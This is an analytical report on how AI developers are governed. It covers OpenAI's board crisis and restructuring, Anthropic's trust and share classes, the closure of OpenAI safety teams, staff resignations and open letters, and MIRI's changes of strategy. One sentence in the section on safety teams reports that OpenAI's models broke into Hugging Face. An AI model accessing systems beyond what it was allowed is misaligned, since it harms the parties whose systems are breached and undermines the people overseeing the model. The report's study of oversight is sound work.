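In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. OpenAI warned investors that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

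Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and about $13 billion in all by 2023, but got no vote on the board. Its licence did not cover artificial general intelligence, and the non-profit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. On paper, a few directors could therefore deny the largest investor access to what might become the company's most valuable technology.

### Five days in November 2023

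On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They needed no one else's approval, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

The investors could not vote to reverse the decision, but the staff could leave. Microsoft offered to hire them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

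Accounts differ on whether the board dismissed Altman to put safety ahead of commercial interests. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts may both be true, because directors who cannot trust the information they receive cannot oversee safety, even if they have no concerns about a particular product.

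Court records later added details that neither side had published. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. He also said that during the crisis the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put its leaders in charge of OpenAI.

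The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the decision last, because the company's value depended on employees who were free to leave. A board in that position needs to explain its decision quickly and convincingly, but this one gave almost no reasons in public.

### The plan to end non-profit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The non-profit would own shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education, but would no longer control the business. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than its founders had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

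OpenAI raised money on terms that made its old structure expensive to keep. Investors who contributed $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion and could cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

Former employees, charities and rivals, including Musk, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states supervise charitable assets. On 5 May 2025 the company announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Those talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell how close either official was to suing. Still,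 this is the clearest known case of someone using an AI developer's legal structure to change its commercial plan, and the officials with the power to do so were outside the company.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Other investors and staff held the rest. The recapitalisation removed the caps on profit, and in exchange the Foundation received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

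Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
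- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, though he can observe its board meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The rule on what directors may consider goes further than ordinary public benefit law, which requires them to balance the mission against profit. But the rule does not specify who decides whether a question is about safety, and almost any release could be described as a commercial matter. The two boards also had nearly the same members. The agreement required at least two of the Foundation's directors to be independent of the corporation's board within a year, but two directors could not outvote the rest. The incidents of 2026 were the committee's first serious occasions to use its authority.

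Under a new agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. The non-profit's board had previously made that decision alone. The panel made it harder for the board to invent a reason to escape the contract, but it also removed one of the few powers the board could have used against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

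### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and sued again in federal court in August. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his donations as a charity and then used them to build a business for private gain. He had started a rival company, xAI, in 2023, so he stood to benefit if OpenAI lost. OpenAI pointed to the 2017 emails as evidence that he had supported a profit-making company as long as he controlled it.

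In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. After a trial in Oakland, a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. OpenAI kept its new structure, but the verdict did not settle whether the company had broken its charitable promises. The case did more to inform the public than to change the law, since Sutskever would probably never have described his memo in public without it.

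### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders tried to recover some independence after selling the company to Google in 2014. They had obtained a promise of an ethics board at the time of the sale, but Google never named its members. For years afterwards they negotiated for a legal structure resembling a non-profit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google had paid DeepMind's losses for years, and the founders had no vote or contract that could compel it to give them the independence they wanted. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain.

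xAI gave up its special status voluntarily. Musk's company registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, with a stated purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The public went more than a year without noticing. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

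Neither structure is known to have stopped a profitable decision. OpenAI's conversion had been difficult because a charity owned property that officials had a duty to protect, and both structures lacked these safeguards. A benefit corporation owns its assets as any other company does, and its owners can usually vote to end its benefit status.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must consider this purpose, shareholders' returns and the people the company affects, and the law gives them wide freedom in how they weigh the three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic warned it might delay or abandon opportunities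 for the sake of its purpose, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to influence who sits on the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This protects the trust from investors, but it also leaves outsiders no obvious way to replace trustees who become passive.

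The latest known trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his appointment a month before the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee who cannot judge technical evidence has to rely on the company's account of it. But the trustees mainly choose directors, and experience of running institutions helps with that.

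Before the listing, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario and Daniela Amodei. As loops points out, the chief executive could normally break a tie. For about five months, then, the trust's appointees were not a majority of the serving directors, though the trust could have changed this by filling the empty seat.

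### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, about a third above the $83 that the first investors had paid, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company has five classes of share, which separate control of the company from the right to its profits.

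| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own together | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters | No |
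| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The Class F share keeps 50.1 per cent of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, so public investors cannot outvote it. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, so four of the seven can usually decide a general shareholder vote. The founders together own only about 10 per cent of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

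The founders can lose their power. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the shareholders' directors in one year.

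Accounts differ on how firm the trust's majority is. Most report that the trust chooses four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it chooses three freely and nominates the seventh director, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. Daniela Amodei can sit on that committee because Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by one shareholder from its usual independence rule. If this account is right, the trust could not dismiss the chief executive against the founders' wishes unless the seventh director sided with it.

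Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, but did not say how large that majority had to be. loops found no way to do this in the company's charter, because converting the trust's special share requires the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. After reading the later filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

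Letting employees reverse the trust's decisions would turn what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023 into a written rule. A reckless or badly explained decision by the trust could not then easily wreck Anthropic. But employees hold shares whose value depends on the company's success, so they might also reverse a decision that was right but costly. The founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth reduces this conflict, as does a voting system in which employees' votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

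### What a listing adds

Public shareholders cannot take control of Anthropic, but they can sue it for failing to balance its duties as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law allows only shareholders to bring such a suit, and in a private company they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, which at Anthropic's offering price would have been a stake of about $22 billion. In a listed company, a stake of $2 million is enough. The lower threshold helps investors who think Anthropic neglects profit as much as those who think it neglects its mission. People harmed by an AI system still cannot sue under this law unless they own shares.

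The share price may affect decisions more than lawsuits do. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders up to a year, so many employees' wealth will depend on the price until at least the spring of 2027. Anthropic's leaders put that wealth at some risk when they announced on 30 November that they were delaying their next model.

A listing also forces disclosure. Outsiders learned much of what they know about Anthropic's voting rules and contracts from documents it had to file to sell shares. OpenAI has not reached that stage, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Potential investors will want to know whether the Foundation's committee could halt a major release, and OpenAI's answer may be the most detailed public account of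 that power so far.

### Powers that nobody has seen in use

No public record shows Anthropic's trust, or the directors it chose, blocking a profitable decision. The company refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed its next model, but its managers announced both decisions, and nobody has shown that the trust influenced either. The company's public benefit status may have helped it make these decisions by giving directors a legal defence for accepting the financial cost.

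This silence is hard to interpret. A board can act as a check without voting if managers drop plans they expect it to refuse. The same silence would follow if directors approved everything, which would be decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Minutes and records of dissent could show which happened, but companies rarely release these unless a court orders it. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly, according to Head Topics. Even then, outsiders may not see the argument that preceded the decision.

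### Whether the mission needed the money

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that they have to build frontier models to make such models safe, and that only investors can pay for this. The amounts raised support the claim about investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, more than a thousand times what OpenAI collected in donations. The claim that safety work requires building frontier models is harder to establish, because non-profits and public institutes do safety research without training such models, though some of that research depends on developers giving them access.

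Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised. In June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so since its founding it had spent only about $9 billion more than it had earned. Some of the later fundraising therefore went into a reserve instead of paying for research already under way. A reserve can protect a company's mission because the company can afford to lose a contract or postpone a product. It also makes suppliers more willing to sign large contracts with the company.

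OpenAI's investors obtained terms that penalised it for keeping its old structure past a deadline, and OpenAI eventually removed the caps on their profits. This partly supports critics of outside capital, who argue that each funding round leaves an organisation with fewer choices. But the investors stayed when OpenAI gave up its plan to end non-profit control, so the terms were less binding than they looked. An organisation that treats such a deadline as fixed may concede more than its investors would have insisted on.

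Anthropic's contracts may limit it more than its shareholders do. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic has to pay for much of the computing whether or not it uses it.

Anthropic's cash at the end of September could cover that first year's bill almost twice, even without sales or the proceeds of the listing. The company can therefore afford a delay of some months, especially as it would keep selling its existing models. A pause of several years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required, would be much harder to finance, because more than $800 billion falls due later and Anthropic is counting on better models to earn it.

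## Safety teams, departures and what staff report

A board can stop a dangerous release only if someone tells it about the danger, which at frontier developers is mostly the job of safety teams. OpenAI closed three such teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and it disputes a report that it closed a fourth.

| Team | Period | Task | OpenAI's explanation | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
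| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people | Closer integration with other research | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No detailed reason, but its leader was resigning | The chief economist's staff, Mission Alignment and other teams |
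| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Help staff and the public understand the company's mission | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Assess catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | The company denies closing it | Separate leads for each type of risk |

### A fifth of the computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. Existing methods relied on people to supervise a model, which they cannot do reliably once it is much smarter than they are. OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. It promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the four years.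 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

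The promise was so vague that OpenAI may not have broken it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it was due 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work. The promise covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If its total had quadrupled since then, a fifth of the old amount would have been 5 per cent of the new one. The promise would have been clear on these points if OpenAI had specified a yearly figure and named the recipient.

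Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources agreed and said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If so, the shortage had more to do with OpenAI's ordinary priorities than with the boardroom dispute.

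OpenAI reassigned the remaining roughly 25 people. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and they put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In James March's terms, this moved effort from exploration to exploitation. This may have been right, since experiments on real models can correct bad theories, but it left fewer people working on dangers that models do not yet show.

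### Readiness, mission and preparedness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Some of his team's projects went to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed 16 months later. Mission Alignment had only six or seven members and mainly explained the company's purpose, so its closure is weak evidence about who can delay a release.

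The Preparedness team matters more because it assessed the risks that OpenAI's safety framework is meant to limit. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and that senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests". Engadget also mentioned staff cuts, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

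OpenAI's spokesperson told Constantin and ETV Bharat, in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), that the team still existed. It had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin, whose article had initially presented the closure as fact, admitted she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

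Both sides agree that different people now lead on different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin had written that no single team had a full view of the risks any more, but Jain, who oversees them all, may assemble one. Only internal records would show whether she does, and whether she can recommend against a release based on it.

On 11 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety with research. Chen (2026) added in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would run both. The merger was reported more than a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so it was probably not a response to the break-in.

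The ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, also left around that time. But ETV Bharat lists several commercial executives who left in the same period, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. OpenAI was losing senior people in general, which makes it harder to conclude that the safety staff left over concerns about safety.

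### Oversight that exists but has no influence

In such cases, critics suspect what Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School calls ethics suppression, in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions (Frimpong, 2026, *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*). The idea is close to decoupling, but Frimpong treats it as a process that can advance or recede as competition, leadership and public attention change. He also distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for its image. Under ethics suppression, reviewers lose influence even though the company may be sincere about its principles.

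Frimpong describes five mechanisms:

- **Reduced escalation capacity:** reviewers can advise but cannot change or delay a release.
- **Temporal compression:** faster development leaves too little time for a serious review.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** speed and technical progress come before ethical concerns.
- **Organisational fragmentation:** so many departments share responsibility that nobody is clearly accountable.
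- **Institutional visibility without operational authority:** the company shows its commitments in public but gives them little weight in decisions.

The last of these is hard to tell apart from ethics suppression itself, so it describes the problem more than it explains it.

Frimpong looked for the pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. At Google, he cites the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. He says both were dismissed, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. He also argues that Google spread oversight across so many units that it became more visible but less powerful. At OpenAI, he cites the loss of safety researchers and changes to their teams. At Meta, he finds that oversight tended to react after releases. Microsoft had well-established reviews and the least visible conflict, but he still takes its case as a sign that mature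 procedures do not remove the risk.

The Microsoft case shows a weakness in Frimpong's method. He used only public documents, with no interviews or internal records, and he acknowledges that these documents cannot show how companies reached their decisions. Yet his definition concerns how oversight affects decisions. He does not trace any release from a reviewer's warning to its outcome, so his evidence is consistent with suppression at Microsoft but does not demonstrate it.

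Frimpong also chose companies partly because they had already had public controversies over governance, and he did not compare them with firms under less competitive pressure. The study therefore cannot show that competition caused the problems. Some of the sourcing is also loose. His source for cuts to Google's responsible-innovation staff is a 2019 article about the closure of an outside ethics board. He supports concerns about Meta's open models partly with a 2018 book, published five years before the first Llama model.

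A 2024 *Washington Post* report comes closer to what the study lacks. It described how OpenAI squeezed the Preparedness tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and how staff received invitations to a launch party before the company knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The claim of shortened testing is specific, and the dates of the tests and the launch decision could confirm or refute it.

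### Together or spread out

Companies have good reasons to place safety staff among the people who build models. Someone who sits with a training team hears about odd behaviour early and can suggest a fix while the design is still easy to change. A separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished, and then its main option is to object. Altman and Brockman made this case in 2024, calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Frimpong also wants reviews built into development.

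One drawback of embedding safety specialists in product teams is that they usually answer to a manager with a release date to meet. Specialists spread across teams may also miss risks that span their areas. For example, a model might fall slightly short of the danger thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement. The lead for each area could clear it, although the two abilities together may make it more dangerous than either result suggests. Long-term research is also at risk, because it seldom helps with the next launch and a product team has little reason to protect it.

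Having its own name and leaders does not guarantee a team any power. Superalignment had both, along with a public promise of resources, and still could not get the chips it asked for. Frimpong recommends both separation and integration, with safety oversight more clearly separated from commercial incentives and reviews carried out inside development.

People who make models safer benefit from working close to the builders, but people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release need a separate budget and a manager who is not responsible for the launch date. OpenAI's reorganisation affected both groups, so it could have improved the work of making models safer while weakening the assessment of whether they were ready for release.

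### The price of speaking

For years, former OpenAI staff risked losing their shares if they described any of this. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the ban existed. If they refused to sign, they would lose shares they had already earned, and if they signed and then broke the agreement, OpenAI could take the shares back. Most of Kahn's sources would therefore have had a lot to lose by giving their names.

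Vox, a news site, revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that former employees could ask to have their agreements changed. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. His signature does not prove he had read the clause, but he was responsible for it. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the ban. The threat may have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never acted on it, so the lack of public complaints before 2024 is poor evidence that staff were content.

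In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate open criticism. They also wanted protection for people who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

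California's SB 53 later granted part of this. It protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not give employees a general right to tell the public.

### The resignations of 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example that outsiders could check. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected more specifically to advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate its users. Her complaint about commercial pressure is serious, though it has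 little to do with catastrophic risk.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew much more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He therefore had no financial reason to talk up the company. He still held OpenAI shares, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so he probably wasn't trying to help OpenAI.

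Coxon did not report any wrongdoing, though Mills calls him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times Australia, quotes posts in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that many at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. Anthropic had recently said, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, but Coxon doubts that competition will let it do so.

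Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was right about what the staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that current models pose no such threat and that Anthropic is "trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate is a personal judgement. His admission that Anthropic has no plan is better evidence, because he runs the relevant research and has good reason to want his employer to look competent.

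### A protest letter signed by the chief executive

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon left, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, and that signing it did not commit anyone to wanting one now.

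A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Calculating the share of staff who signed would require knowing how many people the companies employ and how many saw the letter.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's aim. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

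The letter is very different testimony from the 2024 letter, whose signatories accused their employers of silencing people. These staff asked for something their employers also wanted. Signing carried little risk, although almost a quarter of the first signatories hid their names. The letter is good evidence that people at every level feel pressure from rivals, because it describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but it does not accuse any company of dropping a safeguard.

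The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that nobody would quit unilaterally. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan would be better than panicking. Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, hoped that the new rules would not become excessive.

### Evidence of lost authority

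People who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, or to have lost an argument, and some go on to work for a rival, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic. Those who stay are likely to be more satisfied, and they have shares, a salary and confidential information to protect. A company may therefore look worse than it is because of what leavers say publicly, or better because those who remain stay silent. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so they can't be assumed to cancel out.

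The number of safety staff who leave a company is informative only when compared with departures among other staff. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year because he had lost trust in its leaders, estimated that nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had gone. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers of every kind, so this figure alone doesn't show that safety staff were unusually likely to leave. If they left twice as fast as other researchers of similar seniority at the same company, competition would be a much weaker explanation.

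Judging a reorganisation also requires comparing the safety team's influence before and after it. Suppose the team made ten recommendations to delay releases in the year before a reorganisation and ten in the year after, and managers accepted six in the first year and one in the second. Unless the later recommendations were weaker, the team would have lost authority, however the company described the change. A fall in the number of recommendations would be harder to interpret, because embedded staff may have solved problems earlier or may have stopped raising them.

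The most useful cases are those where the organisation had a lot to lose by following its safety team's advice. Records of these cases would show what the team recommended, who accepted or overruled it, and whether the release date moved. Frimpong suggests asking who can veto a release and whom the safety reviewers report to. This is easier to find out, but a veto that nobody ever uses may matter little.

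By this standard, the best evidence of weakness in OpenAI's safety teams is the Superalignment case, because several people described specific requests and said who refused them. But the case concerned research budgets, not the release of a dangerous model. For Preparedness, the evidence after July 2026 points the other way. About a month after the reported closure, OpenAI rated Astra as "Critical", even though this required extra safeguards. Somebody's risk assessment still influenced the decision, though the rating does not show whose it was or whether they had asked for more.

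## Non-profits, funders and public institutes: their own accounts of changing course

Journalists with sources inside OpenAI uncovered much of what the public knows about its safety teams. Few of them follow non-profits that closely, so outsiders learn about a non-profit's changes of course mainly from its own posts, which it often writes for the donors it depends on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published an unusually long record of such posts. It has changed its strategy at least five times since 2000 and has usually explained why in public.

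### How MIRI came to fear what it set out to build

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about AI smarter than humans as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into how such a system might behave, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong. MIRI says it turned its attention to the risks in about 2003. By 2005 it was giving talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology compiled outside the organisation.

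Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument, since no AI system of the time could have tested the assumption. The reversal was unusually complete, but MIRI had little to lose because it was tiny and had no product or investors.

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built a community of people interested in existential risk and clear thinking. It ran an annual conference, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on rationality. It then sold the conference and turned to mathematical problems, such as how a system can reason about a world that contains the system itself. In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside this one.

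### Research behind closed doors

Through its new programme, MIRI hoped to find a way to build AI that was as broadly useful as gradient descent but whose results people could understand from the start. Developers use gradient descent to train neural networks, adjusting millions of numbers in small steps until the results improve, and nobody fully understands what the finished network does.

MIRI also decided to keep most of this work secret. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, explained that results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. He gave several reasons for this policy.

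One concern at MIRI was that a good theory of safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and makes calculations more trustworthy without making computers faster, with probability theory, which helped researchers invent machine learning. Nobody could have foreseen that use when mathematicians first developed probability theory, and MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble.

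Soares also argued that secrecy would speed up the work. Researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He added that early notes would be of little use to outsiders anyway, likening them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the ideas into equations.

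Soares also expected that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get scientific criticism and show donors that its work deserved support. He thought these drawbacks would be substantial but that research would still go faster overall. The evidence for this was mostly the researchers' own impressions, and people who enjoy working in private may overestimate how much they achieve that way.

### A research programme that failed

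In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In 2018 he had written that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. By 2020 he thought it was moving too slowly for the time left before someone built AI as capable as humans. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began looking for something better.

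MIRI's decision to give up the programme is one of the clearest cases of learning in the field. It followed disappointing results, and the people who made it had invented the programme and announced the change publicly. A shortage of money did not force the decision. In the same post, MIRI reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. It still welcomed donations, but put off making its case to donors until it had firmer plans.

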